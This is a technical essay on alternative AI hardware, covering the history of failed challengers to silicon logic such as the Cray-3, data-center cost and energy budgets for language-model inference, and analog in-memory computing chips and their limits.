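Superconducting logic has since attracted new funding. HPCwire's *How the US Could Achieve Superconducting Supercomputing in Five Years* (2014) reported US intelligence contracts to IBM, Raytheon-BBN and Northrop Grumman for a small working model. In 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute raised $23 million to develop superconducting AI chips. Newer circuits avoid the reset problem, but Gallagher and colleagues wrote in 2012 that fast superconducting memory was still an unsolved problem.

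### Gallium arsenide in the Cray-3

Electrons move several times faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, and Seymour Cray chose gallium arsenide for all the logic in the Cray-3. His goal was about 16 billion floating-point operations a second, 12 times the speed of his Cray-2, according to an encyclopedia entry on EPFL's website. The entry dates the start of work to 1988, but Cray Computer Corporation's *Form 10-Q* (1995) counts the project's costs from October 1983. Cray Research, which Cray had founded, chose to develop the C90 instead and spun off his team as a separate company in 1989.

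The company had spent $357.7 million on research and development by September 1995, with a cumulative net loss of $379.1 million, and had no orders for its machines. Its only tentative customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had canceled in December 1991 after the company missed its delivery and performance goals. It filed for bankruptcy on 24 March 1995.

Accounts of the Cray-3 conflict. The Computer History Museum's *Designer Seymour Cray and the Cray-3* says that the only Cray-3 made went to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which soon withdrew it as unreliable. NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* says that the company built four prototypes and that NCAR's four-processor machine ran from October 1993 until March 1995. An older NCAR page adds that the machine was on loan and ran simulations of the atmosphere and oceans. NCAR's own records are probably the better evidence, so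 the Cray-3 did work, but it was late and nobody bought it.

Gallium arsenide transistors restore signals, cascade and fan out, so they pass most of Keyes's tests, but they tolerate variation less well than silicon transistors. Silicon readily grows an oxide that insulates the transistor's control electrode. Gallium arsenide has no equally good counterpart, so its circuits work with smaller voltage swings and have less room for error. Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, says Cray chose the more demanding of the two basic ways to use the material. The company had to acquire its own chip factory, spend time increasing the share of usable chips it got from a brittle material, and build special robots to assemble the processors. Its rivals were buying standard microprocessors and spreading their costs over hundreds of machines a year, while Cray expected to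 sell about a dozen.

The Cray-3 also needed better memory chips. In November 1991 the company hired Performance Semiconductor to develop a one-megabit memory circuit, but canceled the contract for lack of progress after paying $925,000.

Cray Research's silicon-based C90 reached the market at about the same time with similar performance. Cray's target was also unremarkable by then. The Cray-2 came out in 1985, so a twelvefold gain by 1993 would have been 36% a year. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), ordinary microprocessors improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, or more than 25-fold over eight years. The Los Angeles Times (1995) also attributes the collapse partly to the decline in government funding for supercomputers after the Cold War, and Smith says intelligence agencies stayed with Cray Research partly because it was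 more likely to survive.

### Bell Labs' optical processor and the Lisp machines

In January 1990 a Bell Labs group led by Alan Huang demonstrated a digital processor that computed with laser beams. The researchers said optical machines might eventually handle a thousand times as much data as electronic ones, because many beams can cross without interfering. Their processor had about a hundred switches and ran at about a million cycles a second. Intel's 486 processor, introduced the year before, had over a million transistors and ran at 25 million cycles a second.

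The processor used pairs of optical switches that Miller and his colleagues had developed, which met most of his later criteria. In each pair, the switch that received more light absorbed more of it and turned dark, while the other became transparent. The brighter of two beams determined each bit, so the bit survived when both beams dimmed. Weak beams set the switches and stronger beams then read them, which supplied the gain for restoration and fan-out.

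The optical processor therefore failed for other reasons. Flipping each switch took a fixed amount of light energy, so running the processor a thousand times faster would have taken a thousand times the laser power. The lenses and lasers needed precise alignment, and the switches could not shrink much below the wavelength of light, while transistors kept getting smaller. Bell Labs never turned the processor into a commercial computer. Its researchers moved toward chips that did the logic with electronics and used light only for communication, an approach Miller went on to promote.

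Lisp machines show that a challenger can fail even when it uses ordinary silicon. In the 1980s, Symbolics and a few other companies sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, then the main language of AI research. These processors easily passed Keyes's tests, but they sold in small numbers, and their makers could not afford to redesign them as often as makers of mass-market microprocessors redesigned theirs. An ordinary processor that improves 50% a year overcomes a threefold disadvantage in 2.7 years. By the late 1980s, general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

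### Can these cases support a rule?

The failures suggest that a challenger needs a rival that has stopped improving quickly, memory that can keep up with its logic, and factories that already exist. The two successful replacements can be used to test these conditions.

| Challenger | Progress of the rival technology | Memory | Factories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 1950s | Over 50% a year | Magnetic cores, as before | New | Replaced tubes |
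| CMOS mainframes, 1990s | About 19% a year | Standard chips | Existing | Replaced bipolar |
| Josephson logic, to 1983 | Fast | Key chip never worked | New | Abandoned |
| Gallium arsenide, to 1995 | Over 50% a year | New chip never finished | New | Bankrupt |
| Optical logic, around 1990 | Over 50% a year | No large optical memory | New | No product |
| Lisp machines, 1980s | Over 50% a year | Standard chips | Existing | Overtaken |

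None of the three conditions separates winners from losers in every case. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes even though tubes were improving by more than half every year and transistors needed new factories. Lisp machines used standard memory and existing factories but still lost. Memory comes closest, since both winners could use proven memory and three of the four losers could not. Both winners could also run their customers' old programs, but the Josephson computer might have been able to as well, because its architecture closely followed IBM's mainframes.

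How fast a technology improves after it arrives may matter more than any of these. CMOS was six times slower than bipolar when it arrived, but it won because it could keep shrinking. IBM expected the Josephson computer's threefold lead to narrow from the day it went on sale. Pugh's committee was therefore right to ask how much each technology could still improve, though its first answer was ambiguous even with silicon and superconductor specialists taking part.

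Six cases are too few to prove much. If each challenger had a one-in-five chance of success, three failures in a row would still happen about half the time. Even five in a row would rule out only success rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence. The cases are not independent, because the failures all faced the same rival during the decades when it improved fastest. The cases are also famous, and historians seldom write about projects that a company dropped after a year. IBM's earlier superconducting effort, which used a magnetically controlled switch called the cryotron, fits the pattern. It employed about 100 people by the end of 1956 and ended in 1965, after manufacturing yields proved erratic and magnetic memory improved too fast to beat.

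The dominant technology also seems to be improving more slowly than when earlier challengers failed. Over a ten-year project, a rival improving 50% a year became 58 times better, while one improving at the 30% a year typical of longer records for AI chips becomes only 14 times better. The old failures are therefore a somewhat pessimistic guide to the present. But the incumbent also has far more money behind it. In 2014, *An Initial Look at Alternative Computing Technologies for the Intelligence Community*, by Joneckis, Koester and Alspector, put the industry's yearly investment in CMOS at nearly $50 billion and advised judging every alternative against CMOS's projected performance, not its current performance.

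### Do analog AI chips escape Keyes's criteria?

Josephson, gallium arsenide and optical machines were meant to replace general-purpose silicon logic. Most of today's analog and optical AI chips do only matrix-vector multiplication, and ordinary CMOS does the rest. In an analog memory array, a converter turns each summed current into a digital number. The analog signal goes through one step instead of dozens of gates, so cascading hardly matters, and digital circuits handle fan-out and control.

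Analog chips still need signal restoration. The converter does it by rounding each sum to one of a limited number of levels, which takes energy and chip area. Variation matters more than in digital logic. If a voltage in a digital circuit is 10% off, the next gate corrects it, but an analog cell whose conductance is 10% off stores a weight that is 10% wrong, and the error goes into the answer. Neural networks can tolerate some errors of this kind, while most other software cannot. This difference from the earlier cases is the best reason not to dismiss analog chips because of what happened to the Josephson computer. How much analog chips gain depends on how many multiply-accumulates each conversion covers, which is 256 in an array with 256 rows.

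## How much cheaper would AI computing be if the arithmetic were free?

Analog and optical chips are meant to make multiplication cheaper, but the owner of an AI computer also pays for memory, networking, a building, cooling and electricity. If multiplication cost nothing and everything else stayed the same, buyers would get perhaps 1.1 times as much computation per dollar, or 1.4 times on generous assumptions. A device that also avoided most data transfers between the chip and memory could bring a much larger gain, though mainly for services that handle only a few requests at once.

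### The ceiling

Suppose arithmetic accounts for a fraction f of the total cost of a computation. If a new device does the arithmetic for nothing and no other cost changes, the total falls from 1 to 1 − f, so:

gain in price-performance = 1 / (1 − f)

If arithmetic makes up 30% of the cost of AI computing, making it free would give 1 / 0.7, or 1.4 times, as much computation per dollar. If it makes up 50%, the gain would be 2 times. Arithmetic would have to make up 93% of the cost to reach the 14-fold gain that would count as a jump when ordinary chips improve 30% a year.

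Real devices make arithmetic cheaper by some factor s, and the gain is then 1 / (1 − f + f/s). If arithmetic is 30% of the total cost (f = 0.3), making it ten times cheaper gives a gain of 1.37, and making it a hundred times cheaper gives 1.42. This is Amdahl's law, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in 1967 to programs that can be only partly sped up.

### What the money buys

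The brokerage Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that one gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs about $35 billion to build, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Nvidia estimates $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure reflects more expensive future chips. Bernstein's cost breakdown is the most detailed, with accelerators (the AI chips and their memory) at 39% and networking at 13%.

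The table converts Bernstein's purchase prices into yearly costs, using the rates in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center. The yearly cost is 24% of the purchase price for servers and network equipment and 13% for buildings and power equipment, which last longer. These rates cover replacement and the cost of capital. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, machines running at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other losses.

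| Part of the data center | Purchase price, $ billion | Yearly cost, $ billion | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 13.7 | 3.3 | 45% |
| Network | 4.6 | 1.1 | 15% |
| Other server hardware | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Building, power supply and cooling | 14.8 | 1.9 | 26% |
| Electricity | – | 0.6 | 8% |

The total is $7.4 billion a year. Epoch AI's own model, which also counts maintenance, labor and taxes, gives $8.5 billion, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Electricity makes up a smaller share of the total when the equipment has a shorter life.

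If accelerators cost nothing, memory included, a dollar would buy 1.8 times as much computation. Arithmetic is a small part of what an accelerator costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, at $2,900, and packaging, which joins the processor to the memory, at $1,100. The logic die, the silicon that does the computing, costs under $960, less than 15% of the total, and it also holds caches and memory connections. Across the chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that logic made up 13% of component cost at the end of 2025, and no more than 19% even if every uncertain price is set to make logic's share as large as possible.

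Epoch AI's estimate implies a gross margin of about 80%, and so a price of roughly $32,000. Free logic would cut that price by 3% if Nvidia kept the same profit in dollars, and by up to 15% if it kept the same percentage margin. A 15% cut would equal 7% of the yearly cost in the table, making the ceiling 1.07. Reaching f = 30% would require attributing to arithmetic two-thirds of everything buyers spend on accelerators, most of which is Nvidia's profit.

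A challenger could undercut that profit, which Bernstein puts at 29% of the cost of a data center. On the yearly figures, removing all of it would provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar. But that gain doesn't depend on how the chip multiplies. Bernstein calculates that racks built around custom chips, which are ordinary silicon with lower margins, already save about 19% of the purchase cost, a gain of 1.2 times.

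Lower power use saves little money either. A chip that draws one kilowatt continuously for four years uses 35,040 kilowatt-hours. Adding 20% for cooling and power losses brings this to about 42,000, which costs $3,400 at 8 cents each. That is about a tenth of the combined cost of electricity and a $32,000 accelerator, so free electricity would improve price-performance by a factor of 1.1. At Bernstein's 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $6,300 and the factor is 1.2. Both factors overstate the gain because they leave out the cost of the network and the building.

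### Where the energy goes

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a phase called decode. For each new token, the chip needs all the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Operators usually batch many requests so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

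Moving a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. For Nvidia's A100, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation in the matrix circuits. Its figures for moving a byte are 105 picojoules to read it from HBM, 38 to read it from the L2 cache (a large memory on the chip itself) and 64 to send it to another chip. Fetching one 16-bit weight from HBM therefore takes as much energy as 300 operations. For the newer H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per operation and 93 per byte read from HBM, which raises the ratio to about 360.

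These figures allow a rough energy budget for decode on a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, running on four A100s with 64 requests per batch and 4,000 tokens of context per request. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. The weights fill 140 gigabytes, and each read of them serves all 64 requests. The KV cache is 1.3 gigabytes per request, about what Meta's Llama 3 70B needs. All data read from HBM also passes through the L2 cache.

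| Step, per token written | Amount | Energy, joules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 140 billion operations | 0.098 | 16% |
| Reading the weights | 2.2 gigabytes | 0.312 | 52% |
| Reading the KV cache | 1.3 gigabytes | 0.187 | 31% |
| Sending data between chips | 16 megabytes | 0.001 | under 1% |

Arithmetic in the matrix circuits uses 16% of the energy in this budget, so making it free would improve energy efficiency by a factor of 1 / 0.84, or about 1.2. Communication between chips uses very little energy because so few bytes cross the links, although chips still draw power while they wait for each other. The budget leaves out that idle power, the smallest on-chip memories, and operations outside the matrix circuits. Those operations use about 18 times as much energy each, and a device built only for matrix-vector multiplication would not perform them. Including any of these omissions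 would lower the 16% share.

Very small batches create an error in the other direction. The A100's matrix circuits work on fixed-size blocks and fill empty places with zeros, so with a single request they can perform up to 64 times as many operations as the model needs. Karfakis and colleagues find that this padding and the memory traffic it causes use up to 20.5% of the energy the chip spends on activity.

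Energy measurements lead to a similar answer. Vartziotis and colleagues cite measurements of about 33 joules for an 8-billion-weight model and 645 joules for a 70-billion-weight one, for requests with 500 tokens of prompt and 500 of answer. At two operations per weight per token and 0.52 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic would take 8 and 73 joules, or 25% and 11% of the totals. Vartziotis and colleagues conclude that computation dominates for most of the models they examine, but they count six operations per weight per token. That is the usual figure for training, which adds a backward pass of four operations to the forward pass of two, while answering a request takes only the forward pass.

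Training and prefill do much more arithmetic for each byte they fetch, so arithmetic matters more there. Peak speeds give an upper limit on the gain. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which at 0.70 picojoules each would use 218 of its 400 watts, or 55%. The H100's 989 trillion, at 0.52 picojoules each, would use 514 of its 700 watts, or 73%. If arithmetic used no energy, energy efficiency would improve 2.2 times on the A100 and 3.8 times on the H100. Real workloads seldom reach those speeds. In simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, an A100 with its usual memory but logic that ran twice as fast and used half the energy trained a model only 1.11 times as fast.

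### If the site cannot get more power

The cost figures assume that operators can buy as much electricity as they want, but many cannot. Bernstein calls utility-scale power a key bottleneck, and Ding, Antepara and colleagues say in *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput* that power increasingly limits the largest supercomputers too. At a site with a fixed power supply, chips that use half the energy per token let the operator install more chips and produce more tokens, so efficiency is worth much more than the money saved on electricity.

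The gain depends on how much of the site's power goes to the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure, so the chips use 40% of the total. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) cites 50% to 70%. If arithmetic takes 16% of a chip's energy, it takes 7% to 12% of the site's, and making it free would multiply the site's output by 1.07 to 1.13. For training at the H100's peak speed, with chips drawing 70% of the power, the output would roughly double. It could rise 3.8 times only if the power for servers, networking and cooling shrank in step with the chips'. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency would rise 3.8 times in about four years, or in about five at a more cautious 29% a year.

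The operator still has to buy the extra machines. Accelerators, network and other server hardware make up 66% of the yearly cost in the table, and that part grows with output. Only the building, power equipment and electricity, the other 34%, are spread over more tokens. If output doubles, the cost per token falls to 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83 of what it was, a gain of 1.2 times. Even if the chips used no power, the gain would be at most about 1.5 times.

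The argument still holds for a company that cannot get another megawatt at any price. Such a company wants the most total output from the power it has, so it would pay more for an efficient chip than the chip would save in electricity costs. However, the extra value lasts only as long as the power shortage, and turbine makers are already expanding capacity to meet demand from data centers.

### If the device also saves trips to memory

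A stronger reply is that some of the new devices would also reduce memory traffic. With analog in-memory computing, the chip would no longer have to read the weights from HBM for each batch. This would remove the largest item in the energy budget and raise output per chip. During decode, the A100s in the example spend most of their time waiting for memory, which faster arithmetic alone would not change. Without the weights, memory traffic falls from 3.5 gigabytes per token to 1.3, so the same memory could support 2.7 times as many tokens. If the new chip cost no more than the old one, the cost of the whole machine would be spread over those additional tokens.

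The table repeats the energy budget for different batch sizes, without the padding.

| Requests per batch | Arithmetic's share of energy | Efficiency gain from free arithmetic | Gain if reading the weights is free too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.005 times | 108 times |
| 8 | 3.5% | 1.04 times | 15 times |
| 64 | 16% | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 512 | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

When a GPU handles one request at a time, the largest possible gain is more than a factor of 100, so proponents of in-memory computing can truthfully quote very large numbers. But an operator that wants cheap tokens would run its GPUs with large batches, and the gain over those is a factor of between 1.7 and about 3. It exceeds 14 only at batches of about eight or fewer. Such small batches make sense for services that must answer each user very quickly, and customers may pay extra for those.

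The KV cache limits the remaining gain because it changes with every token, and many of the new devices are slow to rewrite. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attention step, which uses this cache, multiplies numbers that change constantly. A device that could also hold and update the cache would not be subject to the ceilings in the table, but it would have to replace the fast memory as well as the arithmetic.

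Cheaper arithmetic can also reduce memory traffic by changing how people run their models. Karfakis and colleagues simulated doubling the A100's matrix speed for a large model during decode. With the settings unchanged, none of the upgrades they tried saved more than 6% of the energy. When they searched for the best settings for the faster chip, it saved 31%, because it could serve larger batches within the same time limit per user. That is a gain of 1.45 times from doubling matrix speed, well above what the simple formula allows. Still, larger batches can at best make reading the weights a negligible part of the total, so the limit for the 70-billion-weight example is still 3.2 times. Developers could also redesign the models themselves. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which produce all their tokens together and then refine them in steps, need more computation but little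 extra memory or communication. If arithmetic became nearly free, such models would be much more attractive, and ceilings calculated from today's models would be too low.

Ordinary silicon can also shorten the distance data travels to and from memory. Cerebras and Groq, two chip start-ups, filled very large chips with fast memory so that the weights could sit next to the arithmetic. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew this memory and both companies had to add external memory. The newer approach is to stack memory directly on the processor. Placing computing circuits in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut power two- to threefold at the same bandwidth, according to Ma and Patterson, though the stack would be harder to cool. In the simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, stacked memory raised an A100's decode output by a factor of 1.85 without any improvement in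 its arithmetic, and at a lower power limit than the original chip's.

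## Can analog computing inside memory beat digital chips?

Cerebras and Groq chips keep the weights close to the arithmetic. Analog in-memory computing goes further and uses the memory cells themselves to multiply. IBM, several universities and a handful of start-ups have built working chips that do this. They use about as much energy per operation as good digital chips at similar precision, so their main attraction is that they avoid memory traffic. This matters most in a machine that serves one user, such as a car.

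### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Engineers set each cell's conductance, the ease with which current flows through it, in proportion to one weight. The chip sets the voltage on each horizontal wire in proportion to one input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage, so each cell performs one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents entering a vertical wire add up, so the wire carries the sum of the products.

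In the earlier example, a grid with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and a list (4, 5) gave 13 and 15. To compute this in a crossbar, engineers set the two cells on the first vertical wire to 2 and 1 microsiemens, and the two on the second to 0 and 3. The chip applies 40 millivolts to the first horizontal wire and 50 to the second. The first vertical wire then carries 2 × 40 + 1 × 50 = 130 nanoamperes, and the second carries 0 × 40 + 3 × 50 = 150. A converter at the end of each vertical wire turns these currents into the digital numbers 13 and 15. A crossbar with 256 wires in each direction performs 65,536 multiplications in a single step.

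Conductance cannot be negative, so designers give positive and negative weights separate cells and subtract one current from the other. IBM's Hermes chip uses four cells per weight, two for each sign. It also keeps the voltage constant and varies the length of each pulse, so the converter measures total charge. When a grid of weights is larger than one crossbar, designers split it into tiles, and digital circuits add the partial results. A 4,096 × 4,096 grid takes 256 crossbars the size of those in Hermes.

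### Four kinds of memory cell

The type of cell determines how densely a chip can pack its weights and how often it can rewrite them.

Phase-change memory uses heat to switch the material in each cell between a crystal, which conducts well, and a disordered state, which conducts badly. A partly switched cell stores an intermediate value. Writing a cell takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds, and a cell wears out after roughly a million to a hundred million writes, according to *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir, 2026).

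In resistive memory (RRAM), a voltage grows or breaks a conducting filament. Flash memory traps charge in a transistor. Microchip Technology rates its analog flash cell at up to 8 bits, ten years of retention and 100,000 writes (*Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology*, 2026).

The fourth approach stores each weight as ordinary bits in SRAM, the fast memory found on every processor, and uses small capacitors to add up the products as electric charge. A capacitor's value depends mainly on its size and shape, so it varies less than the conductance of a filament or a half-melted crystal. But the cells are large and lose their contents when the power goes off. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, judged that existing designs could not hold more than about 10 megabytes of weights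 on a chip of reasonable size. Larger models would have to fetch weights from off the chip, which in-memory computing is meant to avoid.

Analog memory chips vary widely in how densely they store weights. Hermes stores about 29,000 weights per square millimeter in phase-change memory, and the first chip from the start-up Mythic stores about 420,000 in flash. In November 2026 a team from IBM and the memory maker Micron reached about 5 million by bonding a logic chip onto 3D NAND, the stacked flash used in storage drives. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the device and compares it with earlier ones.

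### Noise and drift

An analog cell never holds exactly the value its designers wanted. To write one, Hermes applies a pulse, reads the result, adjusts the next pulse and repeats, up to 30 times. The conductance of phase-change memory then falls over time:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^−ν

G(t₀) is the conductance at a first reading, and ν is a small number that differs from cell to cell. With ν = 0.05, a cell loses 30% of its conductance between one minute and one day after writing. The chip could correct for a uniform 30% loss by scaling up its results, but a cell with ν = 0.06 would lose 35%, so its weight would still be 7% too small after the correction.

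Le Gallo and colleagues wrote random weights into all 64 of Hermes's crossbars, sent 2,048 random lists of inputs through each and compared the outputs with exact calculations. The errors were similar to those of a digital chip with weights between 3 and 4 bits. Using one cell per weight instead of up to two reduced the equivalent precision to about 3 bits.

Neural networks can learn to tolerate such errors. Before loading a network onto Hermes, IBM trained it further in software, with random noise added to the weights and outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the network then classified 92.8% of images correctly on the chip, compared with 93.7% in software.

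### What conversion costs

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) that outputs b-bit numbers has to distinguish 2^b levels. Engineers estimate its power as:

P = FoM × 2^b × f

Here f is the number of conversions per second, and FoM, the figure of merit, is the energy per level. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) puts FoM at about 15 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) at a billion conversions a second. An 8-bit converter then draws 15 × 10^-15 × 256 × 10^9 watts, or 3.8 milliwatts. A 10-bit converter has 1,024 levels instead of 256, so it draws four times as much, 15.4 milliwatts. At ten billion conversions a second, FoM rises to about 50 femtojoules and the 8-bit converter draws 128 milliwatts, which is 33 times the power for ten times the speed.

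Larger arrays spread the conversion energy over more operations. An array with N rows and N columns needs N converters at its outputs and N digital-to-analog converters (DACs) at its inputs. The DACs use about the same energy per level as the output converters. The array performs N² multiply-accumulates, or 2N² operations. The table shows the highest efficiency an array could reach with 8-bit inputs if only conversion used energy.

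| Rows and columns | Ceiling with 8-bit outputs, TOPS/W | Ceiling with 10-bit outputs, TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 | 7 |
| 256 | 67 | 27 |
| 1,024 | 267 | 107 |

The benefit of size is smaller in practice, because a sum of more products covers a wider range. For random inputs and weights, the spread of the sums grows with the square root of the number of rows, so an array with four times as many rows needs one more output bit to keep the same absolute resolution. That bit doubles the energy of each output conversion, so the fourfold increase in size cuts output conversion energy per product by only about half. Long wires also lose voltage along their length, which distorts the results.

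Converters also take up space. At the sizes Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume, 256 fast converters of each kind would cover about 26 square millimeters, while one whole Hermes core covers 1.4. IBM avoided this by using slow, compact converters. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) consider cell variability and low weight density to be Hermes's main limits and put conversion energy second. Conversion looks like a more serious problem for Mythic, whose first chip has nearly 20,000 ADCs for 25 trillion operations a second, according to *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall*, a post by DCVC, one of Mythic's investors.

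### What the prototypes have measured

Researchers usually quote IBM's Hermes chip at 9.76 TOPS/W, but that figure is for a fast mode that handles positive and negative numbers in one phase. IBM ran all its accuracy tests in a more precise four-phase mode that reaches only 2.48 TOPS/W. Both figures cover only the multiplications. Including the digital work, each step of the largest network IBM loaded used 5.24 microjoules. That network has 4.1 million weights, so a step needs at most 8.2 million operations, two per weight, which puts the chip's efficiency at no more than 1.6 TOPS/W.

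Katti and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 at 5.65 TOPS/W. That figure is based on 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Without skipping, the H100 does half as many, or 2.8 TOPS/W, and its 700-watt power rating includes the memory. Hermes in its precise mode is therefore roughly as efficient as the H100, but its weights behave like 3 or 4 bits instead of 8. If 4-bit precision is enough, Nvidia's B300 reaches about 13 TOPS/W, more than Hermes in its fast mode. Hermes used an older 14-nanometer process, and newer manufacturing would improve its digital circuits but probably not its analog cells.

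IBM's 2023 speech-recognition chip was larger and more efficient. Five of these chips ran a network of 45 million weights, with a loss of 0.9 points of accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues report 20 TOPS/W for the arrays, while IBM reported 12.4 TOPS/W for the whole chip at sustained speed. The table uses the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, which covers arrays, not complete systems.

| Device | Memory | Weights, millions | TOPS/W | Test and accuracy lost |
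|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes (2022) | Phase-change | 4.2 | 9.76 (2.48 in precise mode) | Small images, 0.9 points |
| Mythic's first chip (2022) | Flash | 80 | 5.2 | Pose detection, loss not given |
| IBM speech chip (2023) | Phase-change | 8.9 | 20 | Speech, 0.9 points |
| Resistive-memory array (2025) | RRAM | 0.07 | 20.7 | Handwritten digits, 1.6 points |
| IBM and Micron (2026) | 3D NAND flash | 25 | 4.2 | Small images, 0.4 points with 10 categories and 3.2 with 100 |
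| Digital array (2026) | SRAM | 0.13 | 63 | None given |

The digital array in the last row is the most serious rival to analog in-memory computing. In digital in-memory computing, a logic gate beside each memory cell multiplies the stored bit by an input bit, and digital adders sum the results. This gives exact answers and avoids ADCs and drift. The array reaches 63 TOPS/W with full 8-bit weights, three times the best analog figure in the table. The advertised figure of 444 TOPS/W is presumably for the lowest precision the array supports.

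The array's weakness is that it holds only 131,000 weights, and the 63 TOPS/W figure leaves out the energy needed to load new ones. Reading one byte from an A100's external memory takes 105 picojoules, while one multiply-accumulate in this array takes about 0.03. Each weight would have to be multiplied by about 3,000 inputs per load before the multiplications used as much energy as the loading. The alternative is to buy enough chips to hold the whole model in SRAM.

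### Can analog arrays run a language model?

A model with 70 billion weights would fill about 16,700 Hermes chips, or more than 30 silicon wafers. At the density of the IBM and Micron device, the same model would take up about 14,000 square millimeters, a fifth of one wafer. Only one layer of flash cells in each array computes at a time, but arrays covering that area could in principle pass through the whole model more than 50,000 times a second. So capacity, which ruled out earlier analog chips for large models, may stop being the obstacle.

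In the earlier budget, four A100s use 0.60 joules per token with 64 requests per batch. Arithmetic and reading the weights take 0.41 joules of that, and reading the KV cache takes the other 0.19. At 4.2 TOPS/W, the analog arrays would do the 140 billion operations for 0.03 joules, without the separate step of reading the weights. Reading the KV cache would still take 0.19 joules, so the total would fall to 0.22 joules per token, a 2.7-fold gain.

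This estimate favors the analog machine because it ignores the energy of moving data between arrays and compares the machine's 3- to 4-bit weights with 16-bit weights on the A100s. If the A100s also used 4-bit weights, reading them would take a quarter of the energy, and the gain would shrink to about 1.6 times. For a single unbatched request, the same calculation gives a gain of about 90 times over A100s with 16-bit weights and 24 times over A100s with 4-bit weights.

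The KV cache remains because analog cells are slow to write. In Hermes, if every cell needed all 30 rounds of pulses and checks, writing one crossbar would take at least 14 milliseconds, as long as about 100,000 multiplications in its fast mode. Cells also wear out. If an array held cache entries and each cell were rewritten every ten seconds as one request replaced another, Microchip's flash cells would reach their 100,000-write limit in 12 days, while phase-change cells would last between four months and 30 years. Most designers therefore leave attention, which multiplies numbers that change with every token, to digital circuits. Training rewrites the weights at every step and is more sensitive to numerical errors than inference, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) treats general analog training as an open problem.

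Accuracy is the other question, and so far the evidence for large language models comes from simulation. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, one day after the weights were written to the memory. The model's average score on the paper's tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%.

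They recovered most of the loss without retraining the model, by changing the numbers that the arrays handle. They subtracted the average input, which is known in advance, and added its contribution back digitally. They also mixed each group of outputs so that no single one was much larger than the rest. For example, the outputs (8, 0, 0, 0) become (−4, 4, 4, 4), and digital circuits reverse the mixing after conversion. Because the largest value is halved, the converter can spread the same number of levels over half the range, which gains one bit of precision. In some layers the largest outputs shrank fourfold relative to typical ones, which gained up to two bits. Building converters with two more bits would have quadrupled their power. Mixing the inputs in a similar way also reduced the effect of faulty cells. With these changes Phi-4 scored 72.2%.

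The method adds a modest amount of digital work and avoids retraining on billions of words with simulated noise, which is the main alternative. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) describes an intermediate approach that adapts a pretrained model without retraining all of it. Still, Phi-4 has about 300 times as many weights as the network on IBM's five speech chips, and simulations include only the errors that their designers know about.

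### The thousandfold claim from Peking University

In October 2025 a team at Peking University led by Sun Zhong reported an analog chip that could be up to 1,000 times as fast as leading digital processors such as the H100. The chip solves equations rather than doing the multiplication that makes up most of AI workloads. Given a grid of numbers A and a list b, it finds the list x for which A times x equals b. Amplifiers in a feedback loop with the crossbar adjust their voltages until the currents balance, and the final voltages give x.

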